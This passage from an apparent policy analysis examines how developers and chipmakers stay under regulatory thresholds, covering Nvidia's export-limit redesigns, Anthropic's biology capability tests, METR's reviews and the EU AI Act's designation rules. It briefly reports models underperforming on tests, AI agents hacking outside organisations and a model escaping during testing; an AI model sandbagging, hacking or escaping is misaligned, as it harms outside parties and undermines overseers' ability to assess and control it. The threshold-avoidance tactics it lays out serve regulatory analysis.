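Case-by-case review also depends on the officials doing it. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, adds that Kessler sometimes did so over other agencies' objections. Sellers can try to influence this kind of review by lobbying officials, though not by redesigning a chip.

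### A limit on rented computing

Chinese companies could also leave restricted chips abroad and use them over the internet. A commenter had warned BIS about this after the 2022 rule, and in October 2023 BIS replied that it shared the concern and was considering a response. A rule aimed at the practice took effect on 19 November 2026.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sellers now need a licence to supply restricted chips if they know that a data centre will use them to give companies based in China or certain other countries more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing, which equals about 758 H200s. The limit applies to each data centre, but BIS counts "linked" centres together if they share resources and work as a unit.

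A Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 H200s at each of two unconnected sites, as long as each site's total stayed below 12,000,000. Sites that don't work as a unit are badly suited to training one large model together, but they work well for answering users' questions. Morrison Foerster is advising operators with several sites to consider whether BIS might add their totals together, and whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

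The United States uses numerical thresholds to determine whether most chips need an export licence and which licence applications officials decide case by case. The government can also require a licence for a chip within its published limits by writing to a single company, as it did with Nvidia over the H20.

### Did the limits fail or work?

The argument that the rules failed is strongest for their first year. Nvidia said that China and the other destinations covered by the 2023 revision accounted for 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue while the A800 and H800 were legal. Buyers got the full processing power of the best American chips with slower connections between chips, and DeepSeek later used H800s to train a model that competed with American ones. BIS rewrote the rule after twelve months because it considered these chips too useful. This was threshold arbitrage, as described earlier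 for trading firms, because Nvidia reduced the quantity the rule measured while most of the risk remained.

The evidence after October 2023 points the other way, at least for training. China's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue dropped to a mid-single-digit percentage within a few months, and Nvidia later reported that the share was still well below its old level even with the H20 on sale. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money.

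Demand for restricted chips through other channels also supports this reading. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of them reached China, and that the November rule has delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of cloud business, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of servers and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts is about a million chips. Buyers would have had little reason to use these channels if the legal chips had been good substitutes. But smuggling on that scale, which no choice of threshold can prevent, may have undone much of what the limits achieved.

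The limits partly worked in the case of the H20. Chinese buyers had to pay much more to train models, but they got an excellent chip for running them, which matters more as developers use more computing for each answer. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the ten weeks before the April 2025 ban. Sales since then are weak evidence of the limits' effect, because the Chinese government was restricting purchases for its own reasons.

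### How far does this carry over to model developers?

Nvidia had far more to gain from staying under a limit than a model developer does. It kept a market worth billions of dollars a quarter, whereas a developer that stays below a training-compute threshold avoids the cost of some testing and paperwork. In the condition for avoidance, C was very large for Nvidia, and A was the cost of a redesign plus some wasted silicon. Nvidia's Chinese customers also bore the loss of performance, while the company kept selling full-strength chips elsewhere. A developer that shrinks a training run has a weaker model to sell everywhere, unless it recovers the capability by other means. The chip case is therefore good evidence that a firm will design its products to fit under a limit when the reward is large, but we can infer little from it about how many developers will do the same.

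Nvidia's approach to redesigning its chips does carry over to training-compute thresholds. Each time, Nvidia cut the performance that the rule measured as little as it could, and kept or even improved the performance that the rule did not measure. For a developer near 10^25 FLOP, the uncounted computing includes training a teacher model and generating each answer.

Regulators would find it harder to notice the same thing happening with models. A chip's specifications are on its datasheet, and a laboratory can check them in an afternoon. Developers often keep their compute totals secret, so outsiders could not draw up a table like the one above for models just under the EU's threshold.

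BIS can also change its limits faster than AI lawmakers can. Export rules are exempt from the usual requirement to consult the public first. BIS closed the A800 gap in twelve months and the H20 gap in eighteen. The EU's 10^25 threshold has not changed since the AI Act took effect in August 2024, so a model designed to fit under it could already have done so for longer than either chip stayed under the BIS limits.

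## Are capability thresholds harder to game than compute thresholds?

A developer cannot easily evade a capability threshold by training a model differently, because testers look at what the finished model can do. But at present, the company that trained the model usually decides whether it has crossed the threshold. Officials wrote the limits that Nvidia had to design its chips around, whereas an AI developer mostly writes its own capability thresholds, chooses the tests and announces the result.

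### Thresholds that companies write for themselves

Most capability thresholds appear in safety frameworks, in which developers list the dangerous abilities they test for and promise precautions if a model has them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve published frameworks in 2025. Nine set capability thresholds and eight gave conditions for halting development, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). The frameworks were voluntary at first. California now requires large developers to publish and follow one, but they still choose their own thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* argues that outsiders often cannot compare or audit these thresholds, so a company can claim to be as careful as its rivals while applying a looser standard.

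Developers do sometimes report unfavorable results. In 2025, several announced that new models had triggered early warnings, or that they could not rule out that the models had crossed a capability threshold, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

### How Anthropic defines its two biology thresholds

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, and neither contains a test score.

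A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a known weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results.

A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. According to the footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, the experts might number in the hundreds worldwide, and the weapon could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. The baseline is what the team could do using only the best AI models of 2023.

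Without that fixed date, a developer could argue every year that its new model adds little, because the team could get almost the same help from last year's model.

### Testing Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic does not name the deciding tests in advance. It writes in the policy that AI is developing too fast for it to give highly specific detail. It publishes the tests for a particular model in a report when it releases that model, such as the *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1.

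For CB-1, Anthropic ran automated tests and set a level for each at which it considers the result notable.

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Notable level |
|---|---|---|
| Planning how to obtain a pathogen, first task | 0.81 | Above 0.80 |
| Planning how to obtain a pathogen, second task | 0.87 | Above 0.80 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.58 | 0.221, the experts' average |
| Designing DNA that passes suppliers' safety screening | 1 pathogen of 10 | All 10 |

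Anthropic plans to drop the DNA test because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 may have CB-1 capabilities and treats the model as if it does. It therefore runs filters that block dangerous answers, limits who can get an exemption, and guards the model against theft.

The CB-2 judgment relies more on people. Specialists tried to plan catastrophic attacks with the model's help and rated that help from 0 (no better than a textbook or a simple search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the help comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third rated it 0. No specialist has yet given a model a 4.

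In a separate exercise, five teams, each pairing a PhD biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to work on protecting crops from a fictional engineered disease. The two teams with plant-disease specialists scored slightly higher than the other three, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

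A low score is weak evidence of low capability unless the testers tried hard to get a high one. Anthropic therefore gave most participants an earlier version of the model without its trained refusals, along with web search, research tools and extra time to reason. Even this version refused or did badly on a small fraction of the tasks, but Anthropic believes this did not change its conclusions.

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 was below the CB-2 threshold, citing the model's lack of new ideas, poor strategic judgment, misplaced confidence and mistakes that only an expert would catch. It held this view "with some uncertainty" and still restricted the model's help with advanced biology, as it had for Mythos 5.

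Those restrictions are most of what crossing the threshold would have required. Under the policy, a model at CB-2 needs protections at least as strong as those for CB-1, applied to more kinds of use, and Anthropic must also study the most likely routes to a new weapon and advise policymakers. C in the condition for avoidance was therefore small, and Anthropic had little to gain from interpreting its own test results generously. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, written about Mythos 5, proposes formalising this practice by defining warning levels between the two thresholds. More levels would mean more judgments to dispute, but each would have smaller consequences, so a developer would have less reason to bias any one of them.

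### Where the same wording allows different answers

The crop exercise could support the opposite conclusion about CB-2, since biologists without the relevant speciality did nearly as well as those who had it. Anthropic had reasons to discount this result. There were only five teams, the task was defensive, and the specialists were not necessarily among the best in the world. But Anthropic had no rule written beforehand for how much weight to give the exercise against the specialists' complaints.

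The same gap appeared with Mythos 5.2 in November. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, but no plan has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the model was below CB-2 but asked what kind of higher number would have put it above it.

Naming the number in advance would answer him, but tests become less useful as models improve. Once every new model scores near the top, a test cannot separate dangerous models from merely good ones. This happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

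Developers can also choose how much effort to put into testing. One automated CB-2 test compares the model with 57 people at predicting and designing RNA sequences. The people were told to spend at most two to three hours. The model got two hours of computing and a million tokens, worth $50. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique, estimates that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. More effort can hardly lower a model's best score and often raises it, so a developer that puts less effort into testing makes its model less likely to cross the threshold, whether or not it intends to.

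The critique still agrees that Mythos 5.1 is probably below CB-2. It mainly objects that fewer than ten experts may have supplied the decisive ratings and that Anthropic disclosed no outside check of the biology judgment before release.

The timing of capability tests also matters. Anthropic tests several versions of a model during training, but it may skip slow methods, such as trials with human participants, for a model that does not advance the state of the art. Outside reviews come later. Anthropic's August risk report covered the models it had on 15 July. METR published its two reviews of the report 97 and 113 days after 15 July, and by then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1.

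### Changing the threshold as models approach it

Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. The May version redefined the CB-2 capability threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a site that tracks companies' documents, reports that the old wording covered assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the new wording, a model meets the threshold only if it can replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic called the change a clarification, though its *Risk Report* (2026) lists it as an "updated threshold" among the policy's changes.

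Weeks later, in June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below CB-2, though it called this judgment much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That would have been hard to reconcile with the old definition, which was about helping such people, but it is compatible with the new one, because a model can help an expert team a great deal without replacing its best member.

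The sequence does not show that Anthropic moved the threshold to avoid crossing it. The new definition is more exact, and Anthropic put the wider biology restrictions on Mythos 5 regardless. Still, Anthropic could redefine its own threshold, whereas a trading firm could not change BaFin's definition of a message as its count rose towards 75,000.

Anthropic also changed what it commits to do when a model crosses a threshold. Its first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The February 2026 version dropped that unilateral promise. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The campaigner Nathan Calvin criticised the change, and Anthropic's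 chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended it as necessary for flexibility (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

A company that must stop work when a model crosses a threshold has a strong reason to find that the model has not crossed it. Requiring only added filters weakens this incentive to game the tests, but an honest result then does less to protect people.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused parts of the development of its Astra model after internal tests showed large advances in hacking ability, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI #181* reported that OpenAI classed the model as "Critical" but that a wide release was still on track. Since OpenAI ran the tests itself, it could probably have reported a milder result and avoided the pause. It also decided how much to pause.

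A company can also declare that a model has crossed a threshold and then fail to apply the safeguards. Anthropic introduced its biology filters in May 2025, but they did not run on chats with its contractors until April 2026, which left 133 million chats unfiltered, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself in the August report.

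### What METR could and could not confirm

Anthropic has one capability threshold that includes a number, and it covers AI systems that automate research, including AI research. Anthropic considers this threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers it crossed if AI progress runs at double its earlier rate, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to speed up further.

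In a study at Anthropic that used extensive non-public data, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises these findings. In the same month, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz objected to this judgment.

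The two positions are both defensible because the number depends on the baseline. Anthropic requires current progress to be double both the rate it would have expected and the fastest rate over at least three model generations before AI contributed much. Suppose a capability index now rises 10 points a year, after rising 5 a year on average and 6 in its fastest earlier stretch. Progress has doubled relative to the average but risen by only two-thirds relative to the fastest stretch.

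The test in Anthropic's summaries is also stricter than the one in its policy. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that it did not observe a "sustained, AI-attributable" doubling, but under the policy an expected doubling also counts, and automation need only be a plausible cause.

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reasoning three times this year, with different access each time. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

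The October review dealt with misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and could not check it against the underlying records. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither.

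METR had much fuller access for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore know that METR doubts Anthropic's reading of its own threshold, but they cannot fully examine why.

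### Volkswagen's test results

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-measured case of a product built to pass a test. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published tests of two of them. In the laboratory, both met the American limit for nitrogen oxides, which are harmful exhaust gases. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times.

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency explained why some Volkswagen cars polluted more on the road than in official tests. Their software detected a test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had run, and switched the pollution controls fully on only then. About 482,000 cars in the United States had the software, and Volkswagen put the worldwide figure at 11 million. In 2017 the company agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties.

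Volkswagen had to write special software to cheat because regulators had fixed the test procedure, but the fixed procedure also allowed the software to detect the test. Anthropic reuses many of its tests from one model to the next, but its policy does not require this, so it can replace a test that has become predictable or choose convenient ones. A developer that wants a low score can get one without special software by leaving out a useful tool or giving up early on getting the model to perform well. Models may also underperform on tests without their developers intending it.

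The penalty also differs, because Volkswagen broke the law, while a developer that tests half-heartedly but stays within its own loose wording may break no rule. E in the condition for avoidance can therefore be close to zero. Volkswagen was caught because people with no stake in the result measured the same cars under other conditions. The nearest equivalent for AI is an outside tester with access to the model itself. Anthropic gave outsiders a version of Mythos 5.1 to test its autonomy, but disclosed no such test for biology. A written review, such as METR's in October, is closer to reading the laboratory's paperwork than to measuring the cars again.

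### Closer to the risk, but later

Despite these weaknesses, a capability test has a large advantage over a compute count because it can catch capable models that fall below a compute threshold. A model distilled from a stronger one, or one that uses far more compute on each answer, can stay under 10^25 FLOP and still do very well on a virology test. Better algorithms don't make the test easier to escape either. If developers match a 2024 model with a tenth of the compute, the new model can fall below the compute threshold, but a test of how much a model helps with known weapons would give the same result for both.

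Compute thresholds can be applied earlier than capability thresholds. A developer can estimate its training compute, 6 × P × D, before it rents any chips, which gives the regulator time to prepare. A capability test requires at least an early version of the model. By the time the final version is ready, the developer may have spent tens of millions of dollars on it, so a finding that it is too dangerous to release would be most expensive then.

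Testing capabilities also costs more than counting compute. Paying the nine participants who gave ratings in the crop exercise for 16 hours each would cost about $29,000 at $200 an hour, the midpoint of the outside critique's estimate for researchers who combine biology and machine learning. That excludes designing and grading the exercise, but it is small beside the cost of a large training run. For a leading laboratory, weapons experts and time before a release are scarcer than money. A small company would have to find those experts from scratch, whereas it already has the records it needs to count its compute.

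## Would principles, or a number combined with judgment, work better?

A number combined with judgment should work better than either alone. The number sorts most models with little effort, and judgment can correct it when a developer's choices or technical progress have put a model on the wrong side of it. The EU AI Act already combines the two, but there is no confirmed case of the European Commission using its judgment to bring in a model below the threshold. Developers are unlikely to be deterred by a power they don't expect the Commission to use.

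### What a fixed number does well

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow argued that precise rules cost more to write, because lawmakers must settle the hard questions in advance, while open-ended standards cost more each time somebody applies them. A precise rule therefore costs less overall when the same question will come up many times.

A compute threshold can reduce the number of AI models that officials have to judge. Suppose one official needs three months to judge a model's abilities (an invented figure). The 36 people in the Commission's evaluation unit would need nearly 17 months to judge the 201 models that Epoch AI had counted above 10^23 FLOP by July 2025, but only about four months to judge the 50 or so above 10^25.

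Compute thresholds also save developers money. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 opinion piece, argues that without one, every new model would need expensive tests for dangerous abilities, which only the largest companies could afford. Other proposed filters, such as the number of users, often can't be measured until after release.

A published number also applies equally to all companies. The advocacy group ARI complains in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of advanced models "based on unspecified criteria". Without published criteria, a company cannot tell whether officials held a rival to the same standard.

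### Compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the most careful case for compute, and it recommends that regulators use compute only as a first filter. Training compute predicts how accurately a model predicts text, accuracy predicts its abilities, and abilities predict risk. Each link is loose, so compute is a crude measure of risk.

They conclude that a crude measure should trigger only light duties that a regulator can later lift, mainly notifying the government, testing the model and assessing its risks. The test results should then determine the more burdensome precautions. American environmental officials similarly check whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level before they begin a full risk assessment.

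Heim and Koessler also consider compute hard to circumvent, because a developer who uses less of it with the same methods gets a weaker, less risky model. This is correct, but distillation and the other techniques described earlier change the methods. Heim and Koessler treat better efficiency as gradual progress across the industry rather than as avoidance, and think improvements after pre-training are unlikely to let a model skip several generations.

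Events soon weakened that view. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), o1-mini beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly took far less than 10^26 operations to train.

Heim and Koessler also advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, because later training usually added about 1%. By mid-2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan put later training at 10% to 20% of the total. The EU and California count it, so developers cannot get under their thresholds by shifting compute from pre-training to later training. A threshold is still defensible as a first filter, but capable small models would fall below it and go unexamined.

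### What principles do better

When a rule describes a capability instead of setting a number, developers have no specified quantity to reduce. Under the EU AI Act, a distilled model that matches the most advanced models has high-impact capabilities, however little compute its developer used.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock et al., 2024) describes a more unusual principle, which would cover models whose abilities regulators do not yet understand. American chemicals law already works like this. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies have made in the country, and any substance not on the list counts as new and needs the agency's approval. The principle would stop covering an AI model as officials became familiar with it. A developer could still present a new model as a small update to an old one, so someone would have to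 decide what counts as new.

Principles cause problems for careful firms as well as careless ones. Julia Black, a British scholar of regulation, described several paradoxes in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (2008). Principles give firms room to comply in their own way, but firms that are unsure what the regulator will accept may all choose the same cautious approach. Principles also need enforcement to be credible, but too much enforcement can destroy the trust they depend on.

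A capability description can also discourage research into dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that developers have a reason not to look for abilities that would trigger regulation, and that the public currently learns most of what it knows about these abilities from developers. A compute threshold avoids this problem because developers have to plan their compute anyway.

Vague boundaries also lead to disputes, and the EU is having its first one now. The Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open this month. It is unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. Regulators cannot settle this with a compute figure,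 so every scheme with a number also relies on some descriptions.

### Are principles easier to challenge in court?

The fate of the SEC's dealer rule suggests that descriptive tests are vulnerable in American courts, but numerical thresholds are not much safer. In 2010 the US Department of Energy interpreted a law on "small electric motors" as covering motors from 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower was not small. The court upheld the rule because it found the law ambiguous and deferred to the department's reasonable reading.

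The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Bullock and colleagues explain that a court today would choose whichever of the two readings fits the law better. An agency that turns a vague word into a number can therefore lose, just as the SEC lost with a description. The legislature can protect the agency by clearly instructing it to define the term and update the definition.

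The EU's rules have a firmer legal basis, because the AI Act itself sets the threshold and gives the Commission powers over it. A developer would more likely challenge a particular decision than the Commission's power to make it.

### "Or" and "and" in mixed schemes

Many schemes combine numbers with descriptions, and how they combine them determines how easy they are to avoid. MiFID II covers a firm only if it both fits the description of a fast trader and reaches a message rate, so a firm can avoid coverage by failing either test.

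California's vetoed 2024 bill, SB 1047, changed from joining its tests with "or" to joining them with "and" while the legislature was debating it. The version the state senate passed in May covered a model if it took more than 10^26 operations to train, or if its developer could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. Bullock and colleagues note that the second test was meant to keep the law from going out of date. After companies objected that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced that test with a requirement that a model also cost more than $100 million.

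| Model | May 2024 version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25 operations, performs like a 2024 model of 10^26 | Covered | Not covered |
| 2 × 10^26 operations, chip time costs $60 million | Covered | Not covered |
| 2 × 10^26 operations, chip time costs $140 million | Covered | Covered |

The "or" let the bill cover capable models trained with little compute, and the "and" kept it from covering small companies as computing prices fell. Bullock and colleagues thought the cost test would change nothing at first, because 10^26 operations then cost more than $100 million. Heim and Koessler estimated $70 million. If they were right, the bill would have missed runs of up to about 1.4 × 10^26 operations from the start. They also cite research showing that the computing a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so by now the bill would miss runs of up to nearly 3 × 10^26. Only another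 law could have changed the $100 million figure, because the legislature had fixed it in the bill.

### How the EU's presumption works

Under the EU AI Act, a model has systemic risk either if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure.

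1. The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that its model will meet it, and supplies the information that shows this.
2. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception. It has to show that the model poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
3. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument. If it accepts, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If it rejects the argument, they apply from the moment the model reached the threshold.
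4. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.
5. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new, objective and detailed reasons. If the Commission upholds the designation, the provider must wait another six months to ask again.
6. The Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk and keeps it up to date.

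When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission weighs the criteria in Annex XIII to the Act, which include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, test results and the number of users. The Commission has said that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. A company cannot escape designation by changing one of these figures, because the decision rests on "an overall assessment" (European Commission, *Recital 111*).

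According to the Commission's summary of Article 52, a provider must also notify if its model has high-impact capabilities but took less than 10^25 FLOP. A company that distils a model as good as the leaders' therefore cannot assume that it has no duty to notify. In practice, the company would have to make that comparison itself, and outsiders would find it hard to prove that it knew its model was as good. The Act's remedy, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, is that the Commission can designate a model that a provider failed to report.

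The rebuttal is of limited use to a developer because the model keeps its classification while the Commission decides, so stopping testing before the decision is risky. A developer at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would usually find it simpler to cut the training run by a tenth than to contest the classification.

The provider may have a good argument, though, because a typical model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in December 2026 is well behind the most advanced ones. If the Commission accepted this argument once, dozens of other providers could make the same argument, and the Commission would in effect have raised the threshold without amending it.

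### Has the Commission used these powers?

There is no confirmed case of the Commission designating a model below the threshold or accepting a rebuttal, but it has had little time. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), its enforcement powers began only in August, and the scientific panel of 60 independent experts had first met shortly before. The Commission has also opened a secure channel for people who work with AI providers to report violations. This channel may matter more than the panel, because insiders know how a company trained its models.

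A developer near the threshold has to estimate how likely designation is. Let p be the chance that the Commission designates a model that stayed just below. Staying below then saves the cost of complying, C, only if the Commission does not act, and the condition for avoidance becomes

(1 − p) × C > A + E.

Suppose that complying costs €2 million, staying below the threshold costs €500,000 and there is no expected penalty. If p, the chance of being designated anyway, is 5%, the developer spends €500,000 to save an expected €1.9 million. Staying below would stop being worthwhile only if p rose above 75%, because designation takes away the saving but adds no fine, as long as the developer had no duty to notify. If distillation cut the cost of staying below to €100,000, p would have to exceed 95%.

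A power to designate is therefore a weak deterrent unless the Commission uses it on most of the models that warrant it. It is still valuable for correcting the threshold's omissions, because the Commission can designate the few models below 10^25 FLOP that could do serious harm without having to prove that their developers tried to avoid the threshold.

### Regulating the developer instead of the model

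Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies instead of deciding which models to cover. Their sample law covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the last calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The rules would then apply to all of the company's risky activities, including its handling of small models. Dean Ball also writes Hyperdimensional, the newsletter that called compute thresholds ineffective in 2024.

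American regulators approve drugs one at a time because a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous through anything the company does later. Regulators supervise a bank as a whole because its failings can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight. An AI service used by hundreds of millions of people is more like a bank, since its safety depends on continuous monitoring.

A rule about models would also miss dangers that do not come from any one model. For example, a company might guard a valuable training method badly and lose it to a foreign government, or hire somebody who sabotages its safety systems.

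A company-wide rule also avoids the difficult parts of counting compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask, for example, what should happen if a covered model discovers a better design and the developer uses that design to train a smaller model below the threshold. They also ask how to count a model that keeps learning after release. Several American states could answer such questions differently, and each answer would give companies a new way to stay just under the threshold. A company-wide rule could instead require the company to report regularly on any dangerous new abilities in anything it is building.

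Companies could also try to avoid the $1 billion threshold, most obviously by spreading their spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan respond that American banking, labour and bankruptcy law already has tools against this, including tests that treat companies under common control as one. They add that only five to ten American firms build the most advanced systems, so an attempt would be easy to spot.

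That answer is convincing for the leading laboratories, but their sample wording leaves other openings for companies that spend close to $1 billion.

- A company that spends $800 million from September to December and another $800 million from January to April is below the line in both calendar years if it spends little in the other months. Counting any twelve consecutive months would close this gap.
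- The sample law counts spending on research and development but not on serving customers. A company that uses the same chips for both has some freedom in dividing the bill.
- A company could spin off its laboratory to outside investors and buy the finished models back. Neither firm would control the other, so a common-control test would not combine them.

A spin-off is arbitrage only if the ownership changes but the two firms continue to work as one, for example if the former parent still directs the laboratory's model training and supplies the computers. If the firms really separate, each has less money and fewer staff for large projects, which may reduce some of the risk.

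Companies can respond to revenue tests in the same way. Under California's law, a large software company could sell its AI unit to investors, and the unit would have only the lighter duties until its own sales passed $500 million. The duties probably don't cost enough on their own to make a company sell a business, but it may take them into account if it is already considering a sale.

The more serious objection is that a company-wide rule misses small companies with dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that dangerous abilities may spread to many developers and say they have no very good answer if that happens. They think society would then need to invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. Their proposal works best for new risks that appear first at the largest laboratories.

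US officials are considering a related idea, an industry body that makes its own rules under a federal supervisor. Lawfare describes a version whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer. Someone would still have to define a frontier developer, so the threshold question would move to the membership rules.

### Which repairs are worth having?

Counting affiliates together is the easiest fix, because records usually show which firms are under common control. California already does this for revenue and could also do it for the compute that affiliates use on the same model. This would not help against unrelated firms that each train a model a little further. Counting affiliates together can also combine businesses that have nothing to do with each other, as asset managers complained to the SEC, so the rule should apply only to work on a shared model.

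Anti-evasion clauses are less useful in AI than they seem. A trader with five identical shell companies would have struggled to explain them under the clause in the CFTC's Regulation AT, but a developer that distils a model can truthfully say that it wanted to save money. A regulator could therefore rarely prove that the developer was trying to avoid a law. These clauses are useful mainly against sham structures, such as two sister companies that pass an unfinished model between them.

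Regulators need the power to update the number, but that power doesn't prevent arbitrage, and it doesn't help when the number measures the wrong thing. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by how many million theoretical operations it could perform each second. Ordinary computers soon reached the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and Bullock and colleagues describe the controls as "ineffective at best" for several years afterwards.

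Updating can also be slow. Bullock and colleagues report that an American agency typically takes several months to several years to change a regulation, because it must consult the public first.

Regulators also have to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold. Transformer proposed raising it whenever tests at one level found nothing dangerous. Hyperdimensional objected that a threshold that rises with the largest models covers only companies that already test carefully, while smaller companies soon match those models' abilities with less compute. Heim and Koessler list reasons for each and conclude that the right direction is not obvious.

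If duties rise in steps, developers gain less by staying below each threshold. A developer will stay below a single threshold if crossing it costs €3 million and staying below costs €1.2 million. If lawmakers spread the same duties over three thresholds at €1 million each, staying below any one of them saves less than it costs. However, a developer that can stay below a threshold for €500,000 would still do so, and the regulator would have three thresholds to monitor.

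The EU has two thresholds, but most of the burden comes at the second. Ending the exemptions for openly licensed models at a lower threshold would reduce the jump in burden for the developers who have the most to gain from avoiding it.

Using several measures helps only if meeting any one of them triggers the rules. Heim and Koessler suggest pairing compute with capability tests, to catch the most capable models, and with the number of users, to catch the most widely used. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, already applies its strictest duties to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August, along with Reddit and Roblox.

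A company rarely wants to turn customers away, so it has little reason to keep its user numbers down. But user numbers work well only as a secondary measure, because a model has no users until it is released, and a model that helps a single person make a weapon is dangerous however few others use it.

### Three models under seven designs

These three invented cases test each design against the EU's figure of 10^25 FLOP.

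In one hypothetical case, a software group that spends $1.5 billion a year on AI research trains a model with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP on poor data. The model performs like those trained with a tenth as much compute.

**A distilled model with strong abilities.** A start-up that spends $80 million a year trains a model on answers from a competitor's system. Training uses a total of 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and the model matches the most advanced models on tests of virology and hacking.

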